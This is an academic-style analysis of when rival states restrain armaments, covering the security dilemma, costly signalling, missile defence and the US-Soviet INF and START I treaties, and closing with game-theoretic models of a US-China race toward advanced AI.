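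The scheme is hard to apply because governments can misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 they believed that attack did, so they raced to arm and then to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis thinks that the Europe of those years would have belonged in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Between the wars Britain and France expected defence to dominate again, but German tanks broke through in France in 1940. Mearsheimer rejects the offence-defence balance as a useful concept. That goes too far, because governments' beliefs about the balance help explain their behaviour. But since governments misjudged it twice in 30 years, a government should not stake its survival on its latest estimate.

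It is also hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Some cases are clearer. Fixed forts cannot be used to invade, and most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Jervis could name only two examples of treaties that banned offensive weapons, the Washington agreements and the ABM Treaty. He suggests that states either do not want their rivals to be secure or cannot tell which weapons to ban.

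### Signals that are costly enough

A state can try to raise its rival's estimate of q by showing good faith. Promises are not enough, because a state that intends to cheat will make the same ones as a state that does not. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance, a trustworthy state prefers to return restraint and an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it, but neither state knows which type the other is. A trustworthy state can reveal itself by making a concession that an untrustworthy one would lose too much by copying.

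The standard payoffs show how much a state must give up to prove it is honest. Suppose A will start with restraint if B makes a concession first and will otherwise arm. With δ at 0.8, an honest B gets 15 units in total from a lasting deal instead of 5 from an arms race, so A's trust is worth 10 to it. If B plans to cheat at once, it gets 5 units instead of 1 for one period and nothing extra afterwards, so A's trust is worth only 4. Only an honest B will therefore make a concession that loses it 6 units. Both kinds will make one that loses them 2, so A can't tell from it which kind it faces.

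Some concessions, such as giving up weapons that are useful only for attack, are also a much bigger sacrifice for a state that plans to attack than for one that doesn't. This is one reason it matters whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Kydd applied his model to Gorbachev's unilateral steps in the last years of the Cold War.

The need for costly signals conflicts with the advice to begin with small steps. Suppose S is −20, but A and B put only a tenth of the stakes at risk in the first period. A then loses 2.1 units instead of 21 if B cheats at once, and needs q to be only about 21 per cent instead of 78. But a cunning B will keep the small agreement, giving up 0.2 units, and cheat on the large one. There may be no first step that is big enough to be informative and small enough for an honest state to risk.

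When cheating could bring a permanent advantage, signals may fail altogether. If a cheating B would get 5 units instead of 1 in every period from then on, A's trust would be worth 20 units to B, and a cheating B would give up more to win that trust than an honest B would.

Mearsheimer doubts that states can signal their intentions in any meaningful way. He has also argued that a state can be benign one day and malign the next. Under the formula, A can cooperate without complete certainty, but the second point is serious because even a perfect signal reveals only the intentions of the government that sends it. Suppose A is sure of B today but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each period, including this one, that B will become a cheat. With δ at 0.8 and S at 0, keeping the deal is worth about 12.7 units to A and breaking it first is worth 8.8. With S at −20, keeping it is worth only about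 8.5, so A would do slightly better to cheat first, even though it believes that B is honest today.

Mistaken trust can also do harm. Jervis observes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as though he wanted only to correct limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Knowing about the security dilemma made them more likely to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear.

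### Missile defence as a test

Each of these positions implies an answer to whether a nuclear power should accept a ban on defending its cities against missiles. Such a defence can threaten a rival, even though interceptors destroy only weapons already on their way. Suppose B has 400 missiles and A could destroy 90 per cent of them in a surprise attack. A shield that can stop 30 missiles is almost useless against 400, but it would stop three-quarters of the 40 that survived. B therefore has reason to see A's shield as part of a plan to strike first. Jervis concludes more generally that when neither side can protect its people, the offensive weapons are those that would let one side do so.

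A worst-case planner in A builds the shield anyway, because under a ban B might secretly build its own while A stayed undefended, and B's intentions might change. But a worst-case planner in B responds by adding missiles. To again be able to land 40 after a surprise attack, B needs 70 missiles to survive it, and therefore 700 in total. If B fired first, 670 would now get through instead of 400. A's planner therefore has to choose between guarding against a secret shield in B and avoiding a larger first strike.

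Offensive realists would accept that competition if A could stay ahead. Glaser (2003) reports that they favour policies to prolong China's nuclear inferiority, while defensive realists recommend restraint on national missile defence. Jervis notes that a shield could also make a state's threats easier to believe by protecting its population. But if B can cheaply cancel the advantage, by adding missiles or hiding them in submarines, A has paid for a shield and gained little or nothing.

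The case for defence is stronger against Mearsheimer's reckless state. A small country with ten missiles and an erratic leader may be hard to deter, but a shield that can stop 30 missiles would deal with it. One can oppose large shields without opposing this one, and in 2002 Glaser and Steve Fetter published *The Case for Limited National and Allied Missile Defense*. But the same 30 interceptors still matter to B, so A has to weigh the threat from the small country against B's response.

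The location of the interceptors also matters. If B used them to protect its missile silos instead of its cities, more of its missiles would survive a surprise attack, and A would gain less by launching one. For this reason, some supporters of arms control in the 1970s opposed defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Some American analysts had gone further around 1960, arguing that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in protected silos. A worst-case planner would find that argument hard to accept, but it follows directly from the security dilemma.

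Accepting the ban is a stronger signal of good faith when the shield a state gives up would have been more effective. A state that wanted a missile defence in order to strike first would lose a lot by accepting the ban if it could build one that worked. But if it doubted its interceptors would work, it could sign while giving up little, whatever its intentions. The ABM Treaty was therefore weaker evidence of good faith than a similar promise would be from a country with an effective shield.

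Accepting the ban can be prudent even without much trust in the rival, provided that cheating is slow. A nationwide shield needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can see, as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk showed. A state that saw its rival building a shield would have time to add missiles before the shield worked. S would then be close to 0, and with δ at 0.8 a government could prudently accept the ban even if it thought its rival was more likely than not to cheat. If a rival could deploy interceptors in months, without new radars, each side would have less warning and would need more confidence in the other before signing.

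## The US-Soviet agreements of 1987 to 1991

Until the late 1980s, nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union only limited how far their arsenals could grow. From 1987 they agreed to destroy existing weapons and to let each other's inspectors watch. If gains, penalties and the shadow of the future explain when rivals restrain themselves, at least one of the three should have changed noticeably between about 1980 and 1987.

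### What the two sides agreed

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' medium-range ground-launched missiles. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, put the destroyed missiles at only 3 to 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships, and it let both sides remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. By late 1990 the United States was preparing to reuse warheads from its Pershing II missiles in bombs.

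The inspections departed further from earlier agreements than the cuts did. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues write in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2012) that no earlier arms agreement had allowed such intrusive checks. Inspectors visited sites in person, sometimes at short notice. Five NATO governments and two Warsaw Pact governments also had to let inspectors in, because the United States and the Soviet Union had stationed missiles on their allies' territory.

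In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) followed in 1990 and limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. On 31 July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut long-range nuclear forces by 30 to 40 per cent. In 1991 and 1992 they gave up most of their short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty.

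### What Moscow stood to gain

In the early 1980s, Moscow could expect to do rather well without an agreement. It was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most Western European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. NATO had decided in 1979 to respond by deploying 572 single-warhead American missiles, 108 Pershing IIs and the rest cruise missiles, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this type, but Soviet negotiators refused. According to Bohlen and colleagues, most analysts believed that Moscow was counting on public protest in the five host countries to stop the American missiles.

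Suppose Moscow assigned a value of 5 to keeping its missiles while NATO deployed none, 3 to a ban on both sides' missiles, and 1 to deployment by both. If it thought protest had a chance x of stopping NATO's deployment, refusing the ban was worth 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, so it would refuse whenever x was above one half. These preferences are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but to an American negotiator in 1982, Moscow would have looked like a state in Deadlock, which prefers deployment by both sides to a ban.

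The American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Refusing the ban was now worth about 1, because both sides had deployed. The Pershing II made this outcome especially bad for Moscow. NATO's experts put its flight time at 15 to 20 minutes, but Soviet radar could confirm a launch only after about 10, which left perhaps 5 to 8 minutes to decide how to respond. Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". Soviet missiles of the same class could not reach the American mainland, apart from Alaska. This difference helps explain why the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

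The talks resumed in 1985, and Moscow dropped its demands one at a time. In October 1985 Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons. A year later, at the Reykjavik summit, he offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and in July 1987 he agreed to give them up everywhere. Five years earlier, Moscow had not taken up a proposal that would have let it keep some of these missiles in Europe. The chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, had privately suggested allowing each side 75 launchers there, which would have left the Soviet Union with 225 warheads and the United States with 300 but no Pershing IIs. Officials in Washington also opposed the idea.

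The Soviet Union entered these agreements with its economy in serious trouble. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, put Soviet defence spending in the early 1980s at 15 to 20 per cent of national output. Economic growth halved between 1975 and 1980. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it".

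Even an impatient government has a reason to keep an arms-control agreement if it expects to lose the arms race. With the standard payoffs, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5 for the agreement to hold. If mutual arming is worth −1 instead of 1, the gain from cooperation doubles from 2 to 4, and a discount factor of about 0.33 is enough.

The INF Treaty removed a few per cent of the nuclear weapons and saved little of the money Moscow spent on defence. Gorbachev's plan for 1986 to 1990 raised military spending, and he supported increases until 1988. In 1987 Moscow mainly gained the removal of the Pershing IIs and a better chance of avoiding the next round of the arms race. Money was a bigger reason for the troop cuts a year later, when the attempt to speed up the economy had failed and the budget deficit had reached almost 9 per cent of output.

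Soviet leaders also had economic reasons to want an agreement. Western companies were increasingly sharing research and spreading production across countries, while Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials concluded that these restrictions would ease only if their foreign policy became milder. The American Secretary of State, George Shultz, recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev told him at the December 1987 summit that this was why Moscow had made "such a lopsided deal" on the missiles. Hopes of trade and technology thus made the agreement more valuable to Moscow, though Western governments had promised neither.

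### What cheating would have brought

A total ban on intermediate-range missiles made cheating easier to recognise, because a single missile was enough to prove a breach. A draft that American negotiators proposed in March 1987 would have let each side keep 100 warheads on such missiles, so an inspector who saw one would have had to work out whether it put that side over the limit.

The United States also kept some ability to respond. Its ground-launched cruise missile was a version of the navy's Tomahawk launched from a vehicle, and the treaty did not cover the naval version. It could therefore have rebuilt part of its force without designing a new missile. Returning the missiles to Europe would have been harder, because the host governments would have faced protests again.

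The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk offers some evidence of how well such a response would have worked. Moscow contested for years the American charge that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence. It eventually remedied the breach, although the United States had neither left that treaty nor refused to sign the new one in December 1987. The dispute was still open at that date, so the remedy came only after relations had begun to improve. Moscow may have acted less from fear of punishment than to protect agreements it wanted.

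Cheating by one side would have posed little danger to the other, because both countries had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons that the INF Treaty did not cover. Bohlen and colleagues call these forces "strategic insurance". If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 SS-20s, the United States would have faced a political crisis, but its ability to retaliate would have been much the same. Soviet leaders could reason similarly about the British, French and Chinese missiles that no treaty limited. Brooks and Wohlforth agree that nuclear weapons provided a margin of safety that made retreat easier for many in Moscow to accept.

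Moscow was less secure than Washington against a first strike. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) reports that by 1979 only about 300 Soviet intercontinental missiles would have survived an American first strike, though American estimates ran as high as 650. New American missiles were likely to lower the figure further. Even 300 missiles, many with several warheads, could have destroyed the United States as a functioning country, so this vulnerability hardly affected a deal on medium-range weapons, but it mattered much more in the talks on long-range ones.

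### What each side expected of the other

Neither government expected the rivalry to end soon. In January 1989, Becker and Horelick's *Managing U.S.-Soviet Relations in the 1990s* still advised Washington on how to handle it for another decade. The shadow of the future was long in both 1980 and 1987, but Moscow, at least, had changed its expectations of how the other side would respond to restraint.

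*The Gorbachev Revolution* (Snyder 1988), written while these events were happening, sorts schools of Soviet strategy partly by whether they thought Western hostility depended on what the Soviet Union did. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, thought it did not, so concessions would only make the socialist countries less watchful. In the prudence calculation, he put the chance that restraint would be met with restraint at zero. Gorbachev and his advisers also saw America as innately hostile, but believed that Soviet restraint and serious proposals could make it less aggressive.

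A US presidential directive of January 1983 blamed Soviet aggressiveness on the country's internal system. If that was right, no agreement would make the Soviet Union less aggressive while the system lasted. Moscow also had reason to doubt American offers. In 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic arms proposal to reverse the peace movement's momentum. By his second term, Reagan was more interested in actual reductions.

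The cut of half a million troops in December 1988 was the most visible Soviet attempt to change American expectations. Despite its size, it may not have been the kind of costly signal that Kydd's model requires, because it was partly a saving for a government that could no longer pay for its army. A Soviet Union that wanted time to recover before competing again might have made the same cut. To the extent that economic pressure explains the cut, it is weaker evidence of Soviet intentions.

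Gorbachev seems to have understood that outsiders would judge the Soviet cuts by their relative size. When the Politburo considered publishing the true defence burden to answer critics at home, he refused because the cuts would then look absurdly small.

Becker and Horelick rejected trying to obstruct Soviet modernisation, making Gorbachev's survival the aim of Western policy, and waiting. They recommended cautious, step-by-step engagement, partly because responding to promises alone could weaken Western defences faster than the Soviet side changed. They also warned that if reform succeeded, Soviet leaders might halt or reverse it.

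| | Around 1980 | By the end of 1987 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from cooperation** | Moscow could hope to keep its SS-20s while NATO deployed nothing | American missiles stood in Europe and Moscow feared losing another round | Yes |
| **Penalty for defection** | Satellites watched from above, with no inspectors on Soviet soil | Inspectors could visit, and the United States could rebuild some missiles | Partly |
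| **Cost of being cheated** | Low, because of long-range nuclear forces | Still low | No |
| **Expected length of dealings** | Long | Long | No |
| **Expected reply to restraint** | Each side doubted the other | Moscow thought restraint might work, and Washington was readier to negotiate | Yes |

Soviet acceptance of inspection was part of the agreement, so it cannot be an independent cause of it. Soviet leaders had refused inspectors for decades, so explaining the treaty by its good verification also requires explaining why they stopped refusing. Coe and Vaynman's point about procedures that revealed less to the other side is part of the answer, but Soviet leaders also had to want the agreement enough to look for such procedures.

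The clearest changes were in what Moscow expected from an arms race and from restraint. The three conditions are consistent with the outcome, but they do not explain why those expectations changed. Scholars have sought explanations in the Soviet economy, new ideas, domestic politics and nuclear weapons.

### Decline or new ideas

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Soviet policy changed mainly because of economic decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the slowdown worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. Leaders needed some years to be sure that the slump was not temporary. Politburo records show that they worried about it a great deal in the early 1980s, and they then changed policy as less drastic remedies failed. On this account, the new ideas were largely a response to the decline, and policy would have gone in much the same direction if other people had supplied them.

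Other scholars give ideas a larger role. In their accounts, a crisis discredits an old policy but does not determine what replaces it. Thomas Risse-Kappen is among those who emphasise ideas that intellectuals carried across national borders and into Soviet policy. Janice Gross Stein describes Gorbachev as an "uncommitted thinker" who learned by doing. On such views, a general secretary with different advisers or firmer convictions could have responded differently to the same production figures.

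To test whether new ideas determined how Soviet officials interpreted the economic figures, Brooks and Wohlforth usefully look at officials who rejected those ideas. They find that many drew the same conclusions from the figures. Dmitry Yazov, who became defence minister, recalled agreeing in 1985 that military spending had to fall. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who later joined the coup against him, thought the country's isolation from world markets had held back its technology. Hard-liners fought over particular concessions, such as including the SS-23 missile in the INF Treaty, but mounted no effective opposition to the general retreat.

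Brooks and Wohlforth's evidence shows that decline weakened the opposition to Gorbachev, but it is weaker evidence that a hard-liner in his place would have signed the same treaties. Much of the testimony comes from interviews in the late 1990s, when everyone knew that the Soviet economy had failed. Officials in a centralised party may also go along with a leader whose policy they would never have chosen. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that nobody will know how many hard-liners really wanted to retreat, since the hard-liners could leave the retreat to the reformers.

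Their timing also fits some of the agreements better than others. They date the radical turn in Soviet foreign policy to 1988, when Gorbachev's first economic programme had plainly failed. But he made his main concessions on medium-range missiles between 1985 and 1987, when he was still raising the military budget and expected growth to recover. The American deployment or fear of a future arms race can explain those concessions, but the financial collapse cannot because it came later.

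Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, agrees with Brooks and Wohlforth that power and economics drove Soviet policy, but argues that they start the story too late. He says Soviet leaders and American specialists had both understood the economic problem since the late 1960s, and he finds signs of restraint well before Gorbachev. In December 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not enter Poland even if the opposition movement Solidarity took control there. One of his reasons was that Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet Union. According to later CIA estimates, Soviet military spending grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1970s, slightly more slowly than the economy.

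If Trachtenberg is right, the United States and the Soviet Union could have gained from cooperation long before 1987, and they failed to do so partly because of US policy. In 1973 Henry Kissinger told the French president that détente, the relaxation of Cold War tension, was meant to gain time and "paralyze the Soviet Union" while the United States built links with China. A Soviet leader who had shown restraint could reasonably conclude that he had got little for it.

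By 1987, Soviet leaders had known about their country's decline for almost twenty years, so it does not explain why they accepted inspectors then and not in 1977. The historian Mark Kramer made a related objection to Wohlforth. Kramer argued that leaders were already alarmed about decline in 1980, but that none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have considered his liberalising steps. Trachtenberg answers with the Soviet decision not to invade Poland, which is impressive evidence about policy in Eastern Europe but very different from a decision to dismantle 1,846 missiles.

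Snyder connects the economy with the ideas. Stalin's institutions had been built to mobilise idle labour and raw materials, and by the 1980s there was little left to mobilise. Further growth needed efficiency, which meant more autonomy for managers, more trade and a smaller military burden. These changes would largely benefit the educated professionals on whom Gorbachev relied, and would hurt the defence industries and party militants. Cooperation abroad therefore also helped one side in a domestic political contest. This account explains why the ideas won support when they did, though it leaves open whether a reformer less willing to take risks would have moved as fast.

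Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, argues that if anarchy determined behaviour, the Soviet Union would not have given up its leading role as a superpower. In his account, fear of the consequences of anarchy encouraged some leaders to change their behaviour with the stated aim of changing the system. He concludes that states can escape the security dilemma. This is a strong objection to any theory in which structure alone determines how states behave. It is weaker against an account based on gains from cooperation, penalties for defection and the shadow of the future, which allows anarchy to produce a treaty in one decade and an arms race in another. Lebow's evidence does suggest, however, that leaders can deliberately change the expectations on which these three conditions depend.

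### Nuclear weapons as a cause

Nuclear weapons limited the harm a state would suffer from being cheated in both 1980 and 1987, so by themselves they explain why agreement was possible but not why it came when it did. Weber (1990), in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, argues that they also changed the structure of international politics in the 1960s, once both superpowers had large arsenals that could survive an attack. The two then took on a function that no other state had, which he calls "joint custodianship" of the system. This contradicts Waltz's view that great powers differ from other states in strength but not in function.

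Weber argues that the détente of the 1970s failed because leaders in Washington and Moscow adjusted to their new position in ways that did not always match. For example, American officials expected the SALT I agreement to stop the Soviet Union from threatening American missiles, while Soviet leaders expected political equality. When the two adjustments began to converge, cooperation could go further. Weber's account therefore also involves learning, although it begins from structure. It is hard to show that convergence has occurred without using the cooperation itself as evidence.

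### Whose terms START I reflected

The START I preamble describes stronger strategic stability as a shared interest. Strategic stability usually means that neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Schelling and Halperin had wanted arms control to preserve both sides' ability to retaliate. Cameron argues that the treaty reflected Washington's version of stability, which was considerably more one-sided.

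In 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and 20 per cent on submarines. The US shares were 24 and 50 per cent. Removing a third of each side's land-based warheads would therefore have cut the Soviet total by 25 per cent and the US total by only 8 per cent. Reagan's proposal of May 1982 would have cut missile warheads by at least a third and allowed no more than half of the rest on land. The United States already met the second requirement, with about 32 per cent of its missile warheads on land, compared with about 79 per cent for the Soviet Union.

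American officials had a serious argument for focusing on heavy land-based missiles. A fixed missile with many accurate warheads threatens the other side's missiles and is an attractive target, so in a crisis its owner may feel pressure to fire it before it is destroyed. But the Reagan administration was also developing stealth bombers, submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, and a defence against any missiles the Soviet Union could still fire back. It described these systems as stabilising or said little about their use in a first strike. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on missile defence and sea-launched cruise missiles, and no special penalty for heavy land-based missiles. According to Cameron, the final treaty came much closer to the American position.

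This makes START I a harder case for the theory than the INF Treaty, because Grieco would expect concern about relative gains to prevent such a deal. If the treaty gave the United States 4 units of gain and the Soviet Union 2, Moscow would accept it only if each unit of American gain mattered less than half as much to it as a unit of its own.

The Soviet Union could have accepted START I for two reasons. By 1991 its economy was shrinking by more than a tenth a year, so it could expect to do even worse in an unrestricted race than under the treaty. And if it no longer expected war with the United States, it had less reason to mind an American advantage. Economic weakness also fits Fearon's account of hard bargaining. If START I resulted from the bargaining power that Dulles saw in 1955, it came 36 years later.

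Moscow may still have gained from the unequal terms. Cutting vulnerable land-based missiles may have made both countries safer, even if the United States chose which missiles to cut first. Cameron's evidence is a good reason not to treat the treaty's language about a shared idea of stability as proof that the two sides had one.

### Prediction and hindsight

Soviet decline fits the events of 1987 well as an explanation, but it did not clearly point to them beforehand. In 1982 the political scientist Myron Rush considered that decline and predicted the opposite of what happened. He thought Moscow had sacrificed investment for a temporary military advantage, and he expected it to pursue a more aggressive policy while the advantage lasted. Trachtenberg points out that the CIA soon revised the spending figures behind this argument. Rush's reasoning was still plausible, because a declining state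 may retreat to save money or act before it gets weaker, and theories of power transitions supported the second possibility.

The three conditions do not determine in advance whether decline makes a state more willing to cooperate. Decline makes cheating more attractive if the state can turn its temporary lead into a lasting one, and otherwise makes a long arms race less attractive. Secure nuclear forces on both sides are a reason to expect the second effect. A theorist in 1982 could therefore have predicted that the Soviet Union would not attack, but not that on-site inspections and the elimination of a whole class of missiles would follow within five years.

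Specialists on the Soviet Union disagreed just as widely. Richard Pipes, a historian who had worked for Reagan, argued in 1984 that Soviet policy would improve only as a result of "failures, instabilities, and fears of collapse". Two other experts, Bialer and Afferica, rejected the idea that outside pressure could influence the Soviet system and expected no true systemic crisis in the next decade. Pipes's view proved more accurate on this point. Trachtenberg accepts that American pressure had a large effect, but asks whether the contest had in practice been won before the pressure began.

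Forecasts made after the turn had begun were more accurate. In June 1988 Snyder judged that the new policy was more than a tactic to gain time, and thought it possible but not very likely that economic failure and a hostile world would bring Gorbachev down. In 1990 Weber predicted that cooperation in the coming decade would go beyond the détente of the 1970s and beyond what standard realism would allow. START I and the withdrawal of short-range weapons bear out the first part of that prediction. The second part is harder to assess because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and it is hard to say whether its successor then cooperated as a joint custodian or as a much weaker power with few alternatives. Becker and Horelick had considered limited reform, reaction and radical reform as possible Soviet futures in 1989, but not the disappearance of the state.

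Lebow is therefore largely right that realists fitted their explanation to the Soviet retreat after it happened. The same is true of most explanations based on ideas, since the end of the Cold War persuaded many scholars to take ideas seriously. Explaining an event afterwards is legitimate, but it makes later cases, such as the fate of these treaties, more valuable as tests.

### When the conditions weakened

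The INF Treaty had no end date, but its value to Russia fell as other countries acquired the missiles that Russia could not have. Between 2005 and 2007, senior Russian officials suggested that Russia might leave unless the ban applied to every state. The United States at first supported a global treaty, but no third country was ready to join. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that this was because most of these countries relied on missiles of this range as their main deterrent. The United States later made the same complaint about China. The treaty still restrained the two parties from threatening each other, but it also limited the missiles each could have against countries that were not bound by it.

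Penalties were also slow. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019. If the American charge was correct, Russia had at least five years in which it could break the treaty while the United States kept it. With the standard payoffs and yearly periods, a penalty delayed by five years would deter only a government with a discount factor of about 0.87 or more. The commission meant to handle disputes had not met between 2003 and 2012. NATO backed the American accusation cautiously, calling a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment".

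Because both countries' nuclear forces could deter an attack without the treaty, it was safe to sign and fairly safe to lose. Gassert and colleagues observe that the American withdrawal caused only a brief outcry and that few Europeans seemed worried about a new nuclear threat. When being cheated would do little harm, a government is more willing to try an agreement but has less reason to work hard at repairing one.

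New START, a treaty on long-range weapons that Russia and the United States signed in 2010, outlived the INF Treaty of 1987 and was due to expire in 2026. Restraint can continue after a treaty expires, as it did after SALT I. But New START relied on inspections modelled on those of 1987, and the right to inspect ends with the treaty. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. In 2012 Bohlen and colleagues noted that the United States had far more room than Russia to put extra warheads on its existing missiles. A breakout of that kind requires no new missiles, so the other side might learn of it too late to respond.

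## What rivals would gain from restraint in advanced AI

The United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons they had already built and understood fairly well. An agreement on advanced AI would cover systems that do not exist yet, so the United States and China have to guess what they would gain from it. Most writers on the subject discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the work that matters to an economy or an army, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly every mental task. Restraint could mean developing such systems more slowly and carefully, or not developing them at all.

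### A race that one side wins

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, model the race as a single choice by two countries. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing what the other has picked. In the model, one country is certain to build AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B from using the technology later. If both pick the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control over the system and conflict between great powers.

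The four payoffs are then:

- R (both careful) = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T (accelerating alone) = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P (both accelerating) = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S (careful while the rival accelerates) = xA + (1 − x)B − c

By accelerating against a careful rival, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from the better odds and loses c by accelerating. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which each country does best by matching the other.

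Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The benefit of accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the boundary between the two games lies at c = 2.

| c | T | R | P | S | Game | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | No chance is high enough |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag Hunt | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 | Stag Hunt | 40% |
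| 10 | −2 | 6 | −4 | −6 | Stag Hunt | 20% |

Abraham and colleagues assume that when both countries accelerate, neither improves its chance of winning, so racing brings them only added danger, c. The gain from cooperation, R minus P, therefore always equals c, and deadlock cannot arise in this model as long as c is positive. A government that expects racing to favour it would not accept the initial assumption.

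In the model, both countries also suffer the full harm even when the careful one beats a reckless rival. If the harm came only when a hurried system finished first, the boundary would rise from 2 to about 2.7. If the harm were above 8, a country would then do better to stay careful even against a rival that accelerates, because its 25 per cent chance of winning would be the only chance of a safe outcome.

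Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, an assumption they list among the model's limits. Suppose American officials put c at 1 while Chinese officials put it at 3. The United States then accelerates regardless of what China does. China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, but it foresees the American choice and accelerates too. Even if American officials raised their estimate to 3, China would keep accelerating until it learned that they had. This is why Abraham and colleagues want the two governments to have common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows what the other believes.

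The prize may also differ between the countries. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models and China on spreading their use. If so, China might lose less by coming second. If A − B is 4 for China and 8 for the United States, and the cost is 1.5, only the United States has a reason to accelerate against a careful rival.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

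The cost c combines the chance of a catastrophe with its size. An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, treats them separately. Each side either builds superintelligence or pauses, and if both pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone has a chance p of losing control of its system, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise it gains W and its rival loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out and each side's expected payoff is −pD.

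Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the chance of catastrophe, W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. Pausing is better if this is below zero, which happens when p is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold exceeds 50 per cent only if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm from a catastrophe.

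Above the threshold, neither side has a reason to cheat if it is sure the other will pause. But a government is never quite sure, so it has to consider what it would lose if its rival built in secret. The next table shows how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint for pausing to be the better choice, with W at 10 and D at 90. In the middle column, a rival's victory counts as a loss of 10, as in the essay. In the last column, it is as bad as the catastrophe.

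| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed if a rival's victory costs 10 | Confidence needed if it costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

The essay is right that fear of losing does not change the threshold, which depends only on what a state would do if it knew that its rival was pausing. But that fear makes being cheated worse, so a state needs more confidence that its rival will pause. Even at a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the threshold, a government that dreads a rival's victory as much as extinction would have to be 80 per cent sure that the rival would pause.

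People disagree about whether the two disasters are equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling the worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. People also disagree about W. A reader of the essay objected that a leader might hope to live far longer with superintelligence, and that the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. If W were as large as D, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The author replied that most government officials are not counting on longer lives.

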